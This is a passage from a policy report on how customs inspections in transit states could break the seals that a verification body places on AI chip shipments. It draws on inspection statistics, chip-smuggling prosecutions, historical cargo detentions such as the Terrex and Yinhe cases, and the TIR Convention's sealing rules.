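| Commercial trucks arriving in the United States, fiscal year 2024 | About 15% | No figure |
| Rail cars arriving in the United States, fiscal year 2024 | About 98% | No figure |
| Import containers at West Port, Malaysia, 2024 | 100% | No figure |
| Sea containers worldwide, 2026 | No figure | "Only a fraction" |

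American officers were thus about seven times as likely to scan a truck as a sea container, which matters for servers built in Mexico. The difference has probably grown. In *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation*, Sabatino (2026) told Congress on behalf of the American customs service that it aimed to scan 70 percent of commercial vehicles at land crossings on the Mexican border by the end of September 2026. Sabatino also reported more than 17 million scans in fiscal year 2025, but that total combines sea containers, rail cars and vehicles, so the rate for containers can't be calculated from it.

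West Port, part of Port Klang, scanned about 1.42 million import containers in 2024. In its statement, customs claims to scan every import container but makes no such claim for transshipment cargo, which is most of the port's traffic. A container of servers for a Malaysian data centre would therefore be scanned, while one that only changed ships might not be. Officers open a container if a mismatch between the image and the declared description makes them suspect prohibited goods. An accurate declaration should therefore make them less likely to open it, provided they can recognise servers in the image.

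Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU customs* reports that officers checked only one in every 15,385 items entering the EU market in 2025. These were product-compliance checks, and the items were largely e-commerce parcels, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often officers open a crate of servers.

According to *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, US customs policy requires a radiation scan of every container, and officers who see an anomaly on an X-ray may send the container to an examination station for unpacking. The report does not give the number of containers sent for unpacking. US customs also counts a review of documents as an "examination", so an examination rate would not show how many containers officers open.

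A container bound for the United States may be opened at American request before it gets there. As of September 2024, American officers were selecting high-risk containers at 61 foreign seaports before they were loaded for the voyage. If a scan suggests weapons of mass destruction or other contraband, the Americans ask the host government to open the container. If it refuses, they can forbid the carrier to load the container, or they can mark it for inspection on arrival. The verification body may therefore have to ask the United States why the host government's officers broke a seal.

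These figures all cover ships, trucks and trains, but most servers travel by air. They may also be out of date, because the Journal of Commerce (2026) describes an increase in American cargo examinations. It quotes a shipping intermediary who said that customs inspects all export containers when imports into Southern California slow down. That is one company's account, but it suggests that the risk of inspection can depend on how busy the inspectors are as well as on the cargo.

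### Why the average is a poor guide

Customs services use shipping data and intelligence to choose which cargo to inspect, so a chip shipment's chance of inspection depends mainly on whether officers flag it as suspicious. Suppose officers open 100 of the 10,000 containers a port handles, an average of 1 percent. If they flagged 40 containers and opened 20 of those, the inspection rate is 50 percent for flagged containers and about 0.8 percent for the rest.

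Two cases at Kuala Lumpur airport show how chips can end up in the flagged group. On 5 June 2026, officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in the airport's free trade zone, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Their shipping papers described them as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit stop on the way to another Asian country. On 15 October, officers in the same zone found the 30 servers that Fortune describes, which were declared as electric components. Customs linked that shipment to a syndicate it believes was behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June.

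Neither report explains why officers chose those consignments, but after two such seizures they have good reason to look closely at any crate of computer equipment changing planes there. The Straits Times also reported that, five days after the June seizure, Malaysian customs found 4,760 cartridges of methamphetamine-laced vape liquid hidden in the casings of central processing units. Officers would still have reason to search computer hardware for drugs even if a treaty settled every export-control question about chips.

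American prosecutions have shown officers which routes and disguises to look for. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a law firm's summary of court filings, covers three cases from 2025:

- In Operation Gatekeeper, prosecutors allege that a network exported or tried to export at least $160 million of chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. Workers in American warehouses replaced the manufacturer's labels with those of an invented brand and described the goods as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". One defendant has pleaded guilty.
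- The indictment over Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry, alleges that four people used fake contracts to make it appear that chips for China were going to users in Malaysia and Thailand.
- The complaint over ALX Solutions, a Californian company, alleges that two people sent chips through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia and named such forwarders as the final recipients.

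The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged plan to send chips to China through Thailand. In the March 2026 case, the department alleges that the Southeast Asian buyer bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that a logistics company repacked servers in unmarked boxes before they went to China.

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over exports of servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). The prosecutors said 74 servers had reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 8 through Japan and Hong Kong, and 16 directly. Another 56 never left Taiwan.

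These cases also show that officers miss a lot. Taiwanese prosecutors counted 58 servers that reached China after passing through at least one other territory. In the American case, servers worth at least $510 million allegedly reached China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. So even in the best-known hubs, the chance that officers would open an illegal shipment at a given stop may have been low at the time. The Malaysian seizures came later, after the government had introduced its permit rule and American prosecutors had named the country in several cases.

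Unlike these, a lawful shipment under seal would have accurate papers and a known recipient. American customs already examines fewer shipments from companies in its trusted-trader programme, which requires secure handling and proper seals, and a verification body could ask for similar treatment. However, officers would also learn from accurate papers that the crate contains AI chips, and may then check for a permit. Some security measures would look suspicious too. Morrison Foerster advises companies to watch for routes through common transshipment hubs, repackaging and unusual storage arrangements. A shipment that travelled in plain crates through Singapore and spent a night in a guarded warehouse could match all three.

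### Hidden trackers and Chinese customs checks

American investigators sometimes have a reason to hide that they have handled a shipment. According to Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025), a Reuters report, American authorities have secretly put location trackers in selected chip shipments that they thought likely to be diverted to China. In a 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. The report relies on unnamed sources, but an affidavit from an American prosecution partly supports it, quoting a message that told one of the defendants to look carefully for a tracker.

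The sources did not know who had installed the trackers or at what point on the route. If agents opened a crate to install one after the verification body had sealed it, they would break continuity of knowledge, and they could not explain the broken seal without revealing the tracker. If they installed it before sealing, the seal would stay intact, but inspectors or the buyer might later find an unexplained device in a server that the verification body had certified. American agents have used the tactic since at least 1985, when customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a crate of export-controlled equipment at a Houston airport and put a tracking device in it. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly search diverted servers for trackers, which means opening them.

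China has increased its own checks. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that teams of customs officers were checking semiconductor shipments at major Chinese ports. They first checked that Chinese companies had stopped ordering the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and later also looked for smuggled advanced chips. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told agents that Nvidia's H200 was not permitted to enter the country. China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over fears that its chips contained "backdoors" for remote access or control. Scanning a closed crate cannot show whether a chip has a backdoor, so these fears give Chinese officers a reason to want access to the hardware itself.

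### An American rule that adds a stop

Since January 2026, an American licensing rule has required some chips to pass through the United States on their way to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains the conditions as first published. The US Commerce Department had previously presumed it would deny licences to export high-performance AI chips to China. It now considers applications case by case for chips up to roughly the level of the H200, with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a limit on memory speed. Before each shipment, an independent US-headquartered laboratory must test the chips in the United States and confirm that they do not exceed the limits. The policy covers only direct exports from the United States, so the presumption of denial still applies to chips that would reach China from a third country.

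An H200 made in Taiwan for a data centre in Shanghai therefore has to enter the United States, go to a laboratory and leave again. A direct journey would involve customs twice, on export from Taiwan and on import into China. The detour adds two more customs stages, on import into the United States and on export from it.

On 14 January 2026 President Trump announced a 25 percent tariff on chips in this performance range, which Morrison Foerster say is due when chips destined for certain exports enter the United States. Chips imported for American data centres and some other domestic uses are exempt. Unlike ordinary goods in transit, these chips can therefore be subject to duty. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, the duty on a thousand chips would be $7.5 million, which is a strong incentive to misdeclare them and a good reason for officers to check.

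Under this rule, a seal applied in Taiwan could not stay intact all the way to China, because the laboratory has to unpack the chips it tests. The verification body would do better to apply its seal at the laboratory. Staff there already unpack and run the chips, so an inspector could confirm the chips' identities with little extra handling. The American conditions do not provide for such an inspector, so the Commerce Department or the exporter would have to agree to one.

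### How small risks add up

Even if the risk at each stop is low, officers can be almost certain to open at least one shipment over a year. Suppose a verification body seals 200 shipments a year and each makes two transit stops, or 400 stops in total. If officers have a 2 percent chance of opening a shipment at each stop, the expected number of openings is 400 × 0.02 = 8. The chance that they open none is 0.98⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.03 percent.

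The 2 percent is an assumption that happens to match the American scanning rate for sea containers. Most scans may not lead to an opening, so the true figure for ordinary cargo could be much lower. At 0.1 percent per stop, the expected number of openings falls to 0.4, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33 percent. For a 95 percent chance of a year with no openings, the risk at each stop would have to be below about 1 in 7,800. Few transit states could offer a risk that low without an explicit commitment to leave the shipments closed.

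Direct routing helps in proportion to the stops it removes:

| Transit stops per shipment | Expected openings at 2% per stop | Chance of at least one at 2% | Chance of at least one at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 99.97% | 33% |
| 1 | 4 | 98% | 18% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Removing one of the two stops halves the number of incidents to investigate, but at a 2 percent inspection rate it hardly changes the chance of having at least one. Only removing both stops eliminates the transit risk, but some routes have no non-stop freighter, and a non-stop flight can still divert. Chips covered by the American testing rule can't avoid the United States. Customs officers in the sending and receiving states can still open the crate, though those states will usually be parties to the agreement and can accept rules for these inspections.

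The calculation assumes that a shipment has the same, independent chance of being inspected at each stop, which is doubtful. If officers open a crate at the first airport and fit a replacement seal, officers at the second may notice that the seal doesn't match the papers and open the crate again, or they may accept the first inspection and let it through. If officers find smuggled servers in one consignment, they may also open others from the same shipper or on the same route.

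Policy changes could link the risks even more closely. Suppose all 200 shipments stop at the same two airports, and each airport has a 2 percent chance of adopting a year-long policy of opening every chip shipment. Officers otherwise open none. The expected number of openings is still 8, but the chance of any opening is only about 4 percent. If either airport adopts the policy, the verification body loses continuity of knowledge on all 200 shipments.

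Suppose the verification body instead spreads the same 400 stops evenly over ten airports, each with the same 2 percent chance of adopting the policy. The chance that at least one airport adopts it rises to about 18 percent, but a single airport's policy would then affect only about 40 shipments. A verification body that could re-examine 40 shipments in a year, but not 200, would have good reason to prefer the ten airports, even though it would probably face broken seals more often.

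## What happened when transit states stopped sensitive cargo?

Customs services rarely explain publicly why they opened a container or what they did with its contents. The main exceptions are cases that became disputes between governments. Four of these, from 1993 to 2016, concerned armoured vehicles, generic medicines, suspected chemical weapon ingredients and the weapons of a peacekeeping force. They show who saw the cargo, how long its owners waited for it, and how much a claim of special status helped once officers had decided to inspect it.

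### Singapore's armoured vehicles in Hong Kong

In November 2016, the Singapore Armed Forces were shipping nine Terrex armoured infantry carriers home from an exercise in Taiwan with a commercial line, APL. The ship stopped at Xiamen in mainland China and then at Hong Kong, where the vehicles should have stayed on board. On 23 November, Hong Kong customs ordered them off the ship and kept them. The department told a local news agency that officers had found twelve suspect containers "during a routine inspection", according to FactWire's *Singapore military vehicles seized in Hong Kong* (2016).

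The legal ground for the detention was the lack of a licence, which Hong Kong requires for military vehicles even in transit. The owner did not learn this quickly. *Update on Meeting between APL and Hong Kong Customs* (2016), from Singapore's Ministry of Defence, records that APL met customs officials for seven hours on 29 November and received no formal reasons for the detention.

The owner's representatives also did not arrive in time for the opening. FactWire's sources say officers examined the containers on 23 November, and the army's team reached Hong Kong at 9 p.m. on the 25th. By the next day customs had moved the cargo to its own depot and resealed the opened containers, according to the Singapore Ministry of Defence's *Update on Delay in Shipment of the SAF's Terrex ICVs* (2016). An opening like this would be a serious problem for a verification body, because it would have no witness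 of its own and the replacement seal would belong to the service that searched the containers.

Hong Kong held the vehicles for 65 days, according to the dates in Singapore's official statements. The defence ministry dated the start to 23 November 2016, and The Peninsula's *Hong Kong returns seized army vehicle to Singapore* (2017) quotes the defence minister as saying they left Hong Kong on 27 January 2017. The ministry's *Arrival of SAF Terrex ICVs in Singapore* (2017) reports that they reached Singapore on 30 January. South China Morning Post's *Shipping agent APL and Chinese captain fined HK$99,000* says Hong Kong held them for more than three months, but the official dates rule that out.

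During that time Singapore relied on state immunity, the rule of international law that protects a state and its property from the courts and coercive measures of other states. Ng (2017), in *Oral reply by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, told parliament that the vehicles were "immune from any measures of constraint abroad" because the government owned them, even though a commercial carrier was shipping them. Hong Kong was a favourable place to make this argument because it follows an absolute form of the doctrine, while many other states apply a restrictive form that gives less protection to state property in commercial use. Eugene Tan, a law professor cited in Singapore Management University's *Terrex vehicles*, said it would be very surprising if the vehicles did not come back.

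Hong Kong returned the vehicles but never said immunity was the reason. When the investigation ended on 24 January, Hong Kong Customs (2017) announced that the vehicles would go back "through the carrier" and defended the seizure as a response to a suspected breach of local law. The customs chief said his department had found no involvement by Singapore's government in the breach, according to South China Morning Post's *Debate on import laws in Terrex trial could have ‘major implications’*. Diplomacy may also have mattered, since China and Singapore had a high-level meeting planned for the following month. No court ruled on Singapore's claim of immunity, because prosecutors charged only the carrier and the captain.

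State ownership probably still helped. Hong Kong law requires the forfeiture of strategic goods seized in such an offence, and a private owner would have had a much weaker case for getting the cargo back before the trial. But state ownership didn't stop officers from opening the containers or keeping them for nine weeks. Singapore could accept this because, as Ng said, the vehicles had no sensitive equipment on board. A verification body could not as easily accept servers being held in a foreign depot for nine weeks, even if every one came back.

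Most AI chips belong to companies, which cannot claim state immunity. A government could take ownership of the chips for the journey, but in a country that applies the restrictive form of immunity, it might then have to argue that servers bound for a commercial data centre were not commercial property.

### The carrier's paperwork and the tip-off

The army had left the paperwork to APL. The army's contracts required carriers to follow port rules but let them choose the route. The South China Morning Post's *Singapore military carriers left off cargo manifest* quotes an unnamed source as saying that the vehicles were not on the ship's cargo list. According to Customs Today's *Hong Kong court told seized SAF Terrexes were listed as civilian vehicles*, prosecutors later told the court that the vehicles had been labelled as civilian. Both accounts could be true if they concern different documents,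 and either way the papers gave officers a good reason to investigate.

APL and the captain, Pan Xuejun, argued they had not known about the vehicles. Their lawyer also questioned whether the licensing duty applied to carriers. The judge rejected their claim of ignorance because the vehicles were too big for normal containers and their tyres stuck out from under the canvas. Almost three years after the seizure, the court fined APL HK$90,000 and Pan HK$9,000, and gave Pan a suspended three-month prison sentence.

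The fines came to less than 0.1 percent of the vehicles' value, which prosecutors put at HK$136.6 million. Penalties this small are unlikely to make a shipping company check its papers as carefully as a verification body would want. Undeclared AI servers would also be harder for a captain to recognise than vehicles, because sealed crates look alike from outside. The carrier has to rely on the sender's description, and an error in it will probably go unnoticed until an officer finds it.

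It is less clear what prompted the inspection. FactWire reported that mainland Chinese agents had tipped off Hong Kong customs after the ship called at Xiamen. The customs chief, Roy Tang, said that Beijing was not involved in the investigation, according to Fox News' *Hong Kong denies Beijing role in Singapore shipment probe*. Both statements could be true, because mainland agents could have supplied a tip and left the investigation to Hong Kong customs. China had a motive, because it regards Taiwan as part of its territory. It lodged a diplomatic protest with Singapore within days of the seizure.

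If the report of a tip-off is right, one transit state learned about the cargo and another opened it. A government that opposes a chip transfer could similarly tell the next port that the shipment's papers are false, without touching the shipment itself. Officers there could then act in good faith on information they could not check.

Singapore could have avoided Xiamen and Hong Kong. Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute, found it hard to believe that the army had used a carrier that stopped at both ports, given relations with China at the time. Ng said the reason was cost, because sending all the army's equipment directly would cost three to four times as much. The army already made exceptions for advanced weapons and sensors, such as chartering whole ships, insisting on direct routes and sending guards.

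AI servers would be easier to treat as exceptions, because air freight costs only about a third of 1 percent of their value. A direct charter at four times that price would cost about 1.3 percent. The fourfold multiple comes from military shipping and could be quite different for air cargo, but it would have to be far higher before cost became a serious objection.

### Generic medicines at Dutch ports and airports

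Private owners fared worse in the Netherlands, where customs repeatedly detained generic medicines in 2008 and 2009 while they were changing ships or aircraft on the way to other countries. India later counted at least 19 detained consignments, 16 of them from India. In the best-known case, in December 2008, customs at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport stopped 570 kilograms of losartan, a blood pressure medicine that the Indian company Dr. Reddy's was sending to Brazil. Another consignment contained HIV medicine for Nigeria, paid for by the international health agency Unitaid.

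No patent blocked the sale of losartan in India or Brazil, but a company held patent rights in the Netherlands and asked customs to act. A 2003 EU regulation let officers detain goods, including those in transit, that they suspected of infringing intellectual property rights. Dutch courts had applied it by treating goods in transit as if they had been made in the Netherlands. Under this legal fiction, medicine passing through the country could infringe a Dutch patent even if it was lawful where it came from and where it was going.

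The regulation also governed who could see the cargo. Customs could take samples and had to let both the rights holder and the parties to the shipment inspect the goods. If the same rule applied to AI chips, a rival designer that claimed patent infringement might learn something from inspecting the hardware, even if its claim later failed. The buyer would also worry that the person inspecting the server worked for neither the customs service nor the verification body.

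Customs held the losartan for 36 days. The owner then agreed with the rights holder to take it back to India, so it never reached Brazil. A similar settlement over chips would cause an extra problem under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, in which a technical body approves each transfer of chips in advance. The body would have approved a journey from the sender to a named recipient, but would now have to deal with an unplanned return after the shipment had been opened with no witness from the body.

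India and Brazil took the matter to the WTO in May 2010, arguing among other things that the Netherlands and the EU had violated freedom of transit. Neither dispute reached a panel. In July 2011 India and the EU agreed that in future customs would not detain medicines merely because they were crossing the EU and were patented there. Officers would need adequate evidence that someone was likely to divert the goods onto the EU market. The European Commission put these principles into guidelines in 2012, and the EU replaced the 2003 regulation in 2013.

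The agreement came about two and a half years after the losartan detention. That was far too late for the consignment, but the complaints did help to change the policy without a ruling. The agreement let customs keep its powers but raised the evidence needed to use them. Transit states might accept a similar rule for AI chips more readily than a promise never to open a crate. A tip from a hostile government could still meet the higher standard if it looked convincing enough.

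### The Yinhe and the inspection at Dammam

The case of the *Yinhe*, a Chinese ship with about 600 containers, shows what can happen when a powerful state gives a detailed tip that cannot be confirmed. The ship left the Chinese port of Dalian on 15 July 1993. American officials believed it was taking thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, ingredients for mustard gas and nerve gas, to Iran. China said the cargo for Iran consisted of stationery, metals and machine parts.

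The United States had no legal authority to board the ship on the high seas (Los Angeles Times, *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran*, 1993). The treaty banning chemical weapons was not yet in force, and China had signed but not ratified it. Washington instead pressured ports along the ship's route. *US thwarts 'suspicious' cargo ship* (Richards, 1993) reported that the United Arab Emirates refused to let the ship unload at Dubai. Other Gulf states also turned it away, and it waited at sea for more than three weeks while American warships monitored it and a supply vessel brought food and water.

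Customs officers in Singapore had already tried to inspect the suspect container at American request. *Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst, 2018) presents the recollections of John Tkacik, a China analyst at the US State Department. According to Tkacik, the officers boarded the ship and found the container on its cargo list. The captain agreed to let them see it, but the containers stood so close together that nobody could open the doors. The officers shone torches into the hold and gave up. Tight stowage can therefore prevent the inspection of a container during a short stop, although the Terrex case shows that a more determined customs service can order the cargo ashore.

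Tkacik was speaking almost eight years later, and some of his details are unreliable. For example, he places the ship's stop at Jakarta in late August, when newspapers had been reporting it near the Gulf for weeks. His account of the Singapore search is plausible but second-hand.

In late August the United States and China accepted an inspection at the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi Arabia had good relations with both countries, and its officials led the inspection. A Chinese delegation attended, and American experts advised. Tkacik remembers about 23 people from the CIA alone. The inspectors went straight to the suspect container, found toys and ballpoint pens, and then searched the other containers. On 4 September, the State Department admitted that the search had "revealed no evidence of these chemicals aboard that ship", according to the Los Angeles Times article *No Chemicals on Chinese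 Vessel, State Dept. Says*.

The search took about a week, but the argument over whether and how to conduct it had taken most of August. Much of that delay was avoidable. If the parties to an AI agreement named acceptable inspectors and ports in advance, a sender could ask for a joint opening of the shipment as soon as it was accused.

The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reports that China demanded a public apology and $13 million. The State Department called the inconvenience unfortunate but did not apologise. In *Lettre datée du 6 octobre 1993, adressée au Secrétaire général* (1993), Iran's mission to the UN called the interception illegal and held the United States responsible for heavy losses to individuals. Traders whose goods had nothing to do with the allegation also had to wait.

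Searching the whole ship did not settle whether it had ever carried the chemicals. Some American officials still believed that it had, and that the crew had unloaded or dumped them on the way. "You can't track a ship minute by minute," one said. Stanford News Service reported that Hua Di, a Chinese missile specialist, said China had removed the chemicals before the ship sailed. The intelligence may also have been wrong. Inspectors at Dammam could not tell which account was true, because no neutral party had recorded and sealed the cargo at Dalian.

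The sender of chips under a verification seal would be in a better position, because inspectors at a joint opening could compare the contents with the list made before departure and check any seals on the inner crates. The sender might therefore want the inspection more than the accuser does.

A few months later, inspectors at a Saudi port searched the *Asian Senator*, a German ship with cargo from China, and did find banned chemicals. This time there was no diplomatic confrontation, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Banned Chemicals Found on Ship With Cargo From China*. American officials stressed that the ship was not Chinese and that they had no indication that the Chinese authorities knew of the shipment, though they did not yet know who was responsible. The ship had already called at Busan, Hong Kong and Singapore. The *Yinhe* incident had embarrassed American intelligence,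 but Saudi Arabia was evidently still willing to inspect another ship.

### Peacekeepers' weapons in South Sudan

In South Sudan, officers found prohibited contents in cargo that already had the kind of legal protection a verification body might seek. The country was the cargo's destination rather than a transit state, but its officers faced a similar choice between respecting an international organisation's privileges and inspecting the cargo. On 6 March 2014, officers at Rumbek, in the centre of the country, stopped trucks carrying supplies for the UN peacekeeping mission. In containers labelled as general goods, they found weapons and ammunition belonging to a Ghanaian battalion on its way to Bentiu, a northern town that had changed hands in the civil war.

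The UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities protects its property from search "wherever located and by whomsoever held". The UN's model agreement with states that host peacekeepers extends this protection to equipment that contributing countries bring. The officers therefore needed the UN's consent to search. But once they found weapons under a false label, the government hardly had to defend the search. Because its own officers had opened the containers, it could publish its version of events before the UN investigated.

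The mission admitted within days that several containers were mislabeled, and said that the weapons were in them by mistake. The shipment also broke the mission's policy during the conflict, which was to fly weapons to its troops rather than send them by road. UN headquarters sent a team to investigate. Meanwhile, government officials accused the mission of arming the rebels, and demonstrators marched against it in Juba, the capital.

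The mission kept its legal immunity but had more trouble using it. UN reports from the following months describe officials obstructing its movements and trying to search its vehicles. Such obstruction had started before March, so the labels cannot explain all of it. But because of the labels, any officer at a roadblock had a reasonable response when told that UN cargo was none of the government's business.

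A verification body would face the same difficulty after a single bad declaration. Its seal is a sign to customs officers that someone trustworthy has checked the contents. If they open one sealed crate and find undeclared chips or anything else that should not be there, they will have reason to doubt every crate with that seal, including those from other senders. An innocent packing error could do nearly as much damage as smuggling, because officers would have no quick way to tell the two apart.

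Fear of theft could lead shippers to describe AI servers vaguely, perhaps as "computer components", the description on the servers that Malaysian customs seized in June 2026. The inspectors who seal a crate could prevent this by checking its packing list and customs description before they close it. That would make the verification body partly responsible for the accuracy of the papers, which it might not want, but false papers will hurt its reputation in any case.

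### Why the four cases give no inspection rate

These cases became well known because governments fought over them, so they can't show how often customs services open sensitive cargo. Calculating an inspection rate also requires the number of shipments that passed without trouble, which is usually missing. After the Terrex seizure, Hong Kong customs refused to say how many similar cases it had found.

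Singapore provided part of the missing figure. Ng said that the army moved more than 700 vehicles and other large items a year by commercial carrier and had followed the same procedures for over 30 years "without any significant incidents". At 700 a year, that would be about 21,000 movements, and the nine Terrex vehicles would be roughly 0.04 percent of them. However, the army may have moved fewer in earlier years, and vehicles travel in groups, so the rate per shipment could be higher or lower. Ng also referred only to significant incidents, so if an officer opened a container, looked inside and closed it again, the army might not have counted it, or even known.

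Prosecution records have a similar gap. Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department's *Prosecution Statistics* lists fines totalling HK$63,000 between July and December 2024 for importing or exporting strategic goods without a proper licence. The goods included encryption hardware and electronic components, so small cases involving technology close to AI chips occur without making international news. But the list covers only offences that ended in a fine, so it leaves out lawful shipments that officers opened and released, which a verification body would most need to count.

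The four cases are just as poor a guide to how long an inspection takes. Ministers and journalists notice detentions that last 36 or 65 days, but not an inspection in which an officer opens a crate of servers, checks a few labels and releases it the same afternoon. Even that short inspection leaves the verification body with a broken seal.

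## How much protection do TIR customs seals give?

Under the TIR system (*Transports Internationaux Routiers*), trucks carry sealed loads across international borders, and customs officers normally leave the loads shut at each one. TIR is probably the closest that general customs law comes to a promise not to open a container. A small group of European countries started it in 1949, and the current treaty, the TIR Convention, dates from 1975. Before TIR, each country on a route often inspected the load and demanded its own financial security for duties. UNECE's *TIR Handbook* (2018), which reprints the convention with official notes, describes TIR as replacing those national procedures while still protecting each state's revenue.

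### A TIR journey, from sealing to discharge

A national authority first has to approve the vehicle or container. According to *Transport Internationaux Routiers (TIR)*, the British government's customs guidance, it should be built so that once officers seal the load compartment, nobody can add or remove goods without leaving visible traces or breaking the seal. The World Customs Organization's requirements for sealed containers are much the same.

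The operator also needs a TIR carnet, a booklet that is both the customs document for the whole journey and proof of a financial guarantee. The International Road Transport Union (IRU), an industry body in Geneva, prints the carnets, and national transport associations issue them. The operator lists the goods on the carnet's manifest and takes the vehicle to a customs office of departure. Officers there check the load against the manifest, seal the compartment, write the seal number in the carnet and keep one of its vouchers.

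When the truck leaves the country, border officers check the seal and tear out a second voucher, which they send to the office of departure. If the two vouchers match, customs discharges the operation, meaning it accepts that this country's part of the journey ended correctly. Each transit state repeats the procedure when the truck enters and leaves. If a truck crosses two transit states, border officers check the seal six times, so investigators can usually tell in which country someone broke it. At the destination, officers remove the seal and the goods go to import clearance or a warehouse.

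Nobody pays duty while the goods are in transit. If goods disappear, customs first tries to collect the duties and taxes from whoever is directly liable. If that fails, the transport association in the country where customs found the problem has to pay. It then recovers the money through an international chain of associations and insurers that IRU manages. UNECE recommends that states limit these claims to €100,000 per carnet.

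### When may officers open the load?

Under Article 5 of the convention, sealed goods "shall not as a general rule be subjected to examination" at customs offices along the route, but to prevent abuses, officers may examine them "in exceptional cases, and particularly when irregularity is suspected". The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Consolidated Text of the Customs Convention on the International Transport of Goods* (1983) has the same wording, so states have worked under this rule for more than four decades.

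The word "particularly" makes suspicion the main example of an exceptional case, but not a condition for opening the load. An official note to Article 5 confirms that officers may still carry out spot checks, which should be "very limited in number", but it sets no numerical limit. Article 5 doesn't require officers to notify the owner, wait for a witness or get anyone else's approval. IRU's *Seamless connectivity* (2025) tells customers that TIR goods are "only reopened at their destination". This is normally true, but the convention doesn't guarantee it.

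The note's reason for restraint is that customs officers at the office of departure have already certified the checks made there. A transit state that trusts that office has little to gain from a second inspection. If it suspects the sending government of helping to disguise a chip shipment, that reason no longer applies, and Article 5 allows its officers to act on the suspicion.

Article 47 may matter even more for AI chips because it lets states keep national restrictions and controls based on public security, among other grounds. According to the official comment, states should keep these controls to a minimum and should not use the article to justify extra customs requirements. A licensing rule for strategic goods would probably count as a public security control, so officers could open a sealed load to check whether its chips needed a permit.

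A state that abuses these exceptions faces little legal risk. The convention provides for binding arbitration but lets states opt out, and China, India and Russia have all done so. Nor did the convention stop Russia, a major member, from departing from a central rule. It rules out additional security, but in 2013 Russia's customs service began demanding national guarantees on top of the TIR guarantee. The number of carnets that IRU supplied to Russia's association fell from 598,000 in 2012 to 163,900 in 2015, according to UNECE, though the dispute was probably not the only cause.

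### Who may break the seal?

Normally only customs may break a TIR seal, which can cause trouble for the carrier. UNECE's *Transport of illegal immigrants* (2001), a note for the working party that oversees customs transport rules, discusses drivers who suspected that people had hidden in a sealed compartment and asked customs to open it. Officers often refused, because the convention had no specific provision for such requests and an examination took time and staff.

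The note proposed a comment that customs should not refuse these requests. It included, in square brackets, an exception for requests that officers considered unjustified, which the working party could keep or delete. States adopted a version that includes the exception and makes the carrier pay for the examination.

This gives a verification body a possible but weak route to a joint opening. The body has no standing under TIR, so it would have to persuade the carrier to make the request, and customs could still refuse. The working party also observed that customs often lacked sole authority over investigations into illegal immigration, which involved police and border guards. A promise from customs alone would not bind those agencies, just as it would not bind aviation security screeners.

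### What officers must record

TIR is stricter about what happens after an opening. Officers who examine a load must record the new seals (Articles 24 and 35) and details of their checks (Article 24) in the carnet. They make the entry on the vouchers for their own country and on all the vouchers that remain, so every later customs office can see it. If they take samples, they must record full particulars on the manifest.

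If a seal breaks in an accident or a theft, the driver should get an official statement from a local authority on the certified report, a form at the back of the carnet. British officers who attend an incident check the load against the manifest and reseal the vehicle. If they can't check the load, they write "Not examined en route" on the report.

These records would help a verification body distinguish lawful openings from smuggling. In the earlier example, the body found 21 broken seals. Customs had broken 20 of them and a smuggler had broken one. Under TIR's rules, each of the 20 lawful openings should have an entry that matches a voucher held by the customs service. The smuggler would have to forge an entry and hope that nobody checked it against the customs service's vouchers. The body could then concentrate on the one seal without a confirmed explanation.

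The record still can't restore continuity of knowledge, because the verification body would have to take the officers' word for what they did. The record also stays in the carrier's booklet and in customs files, and the convention doesn't require customs to send a copy to an outside inspectorate.

### What the seal and guarantee leave out for AI chips

A TIR seal is a poor guarantee of what is in the compartment. The office of departure must at least confirm that the manifest matches the export and commercial papers. Officers "may also have to examine the goods", but the convention doesn't require them to identify each item. UNECE acknowledges that descriptions in carnets are often very vague and omit the value of the goods. Such descriptions may be enough to calculate duty on a load of furniture, but they aren't enough for a verification body, which has to identify every server.

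The guarantee also does nothing to recover missing chips, because it only compensates a state for lost taxes. Even those taxes could far exceed the guarantee. One truck could carry the 30 servers, worth $12.2 million, that Malaysian customs seized in October 2026. At an assumed tax rate of 20 percent, a state would have about $2.4 million at risk, and the €100,000 guarantee would cover roughly 5 percent of it. The convention does not let customs demand a deposit for the rest. But officers may consider the amount at risk when they decide whether a truck needs an escort, and a load of AI servers would give them a strong case for one.

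The seal also belongs to customs. Under Article 22, officers must normally accept an intact customs seal from another party and give it the same legal protection as their own. A verification seal on the same door would have neither benefit. Article 19 may offer a way around this, because it allows "duly authorized persons" to apply customs seals under the responsibility of the customs service at departure. If that service authorised the verification body's inspectors, their seal could double as a customs seal and other parties would have to recognise it, though they could still break it under Article 5.

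### Road transport and the main chip hubs

Most AI servers travel by air, whereas TIR requires at least part of the journey to be by road, though that part can be short. The British guidance allows approved containers to travel the rest of the way by air, rail or sea, so a container could in principle be trucked to an airport, flown, and then trucked onward. But the goods must stay in the same container throughout, and customs at each airport must be able to process the carnet.

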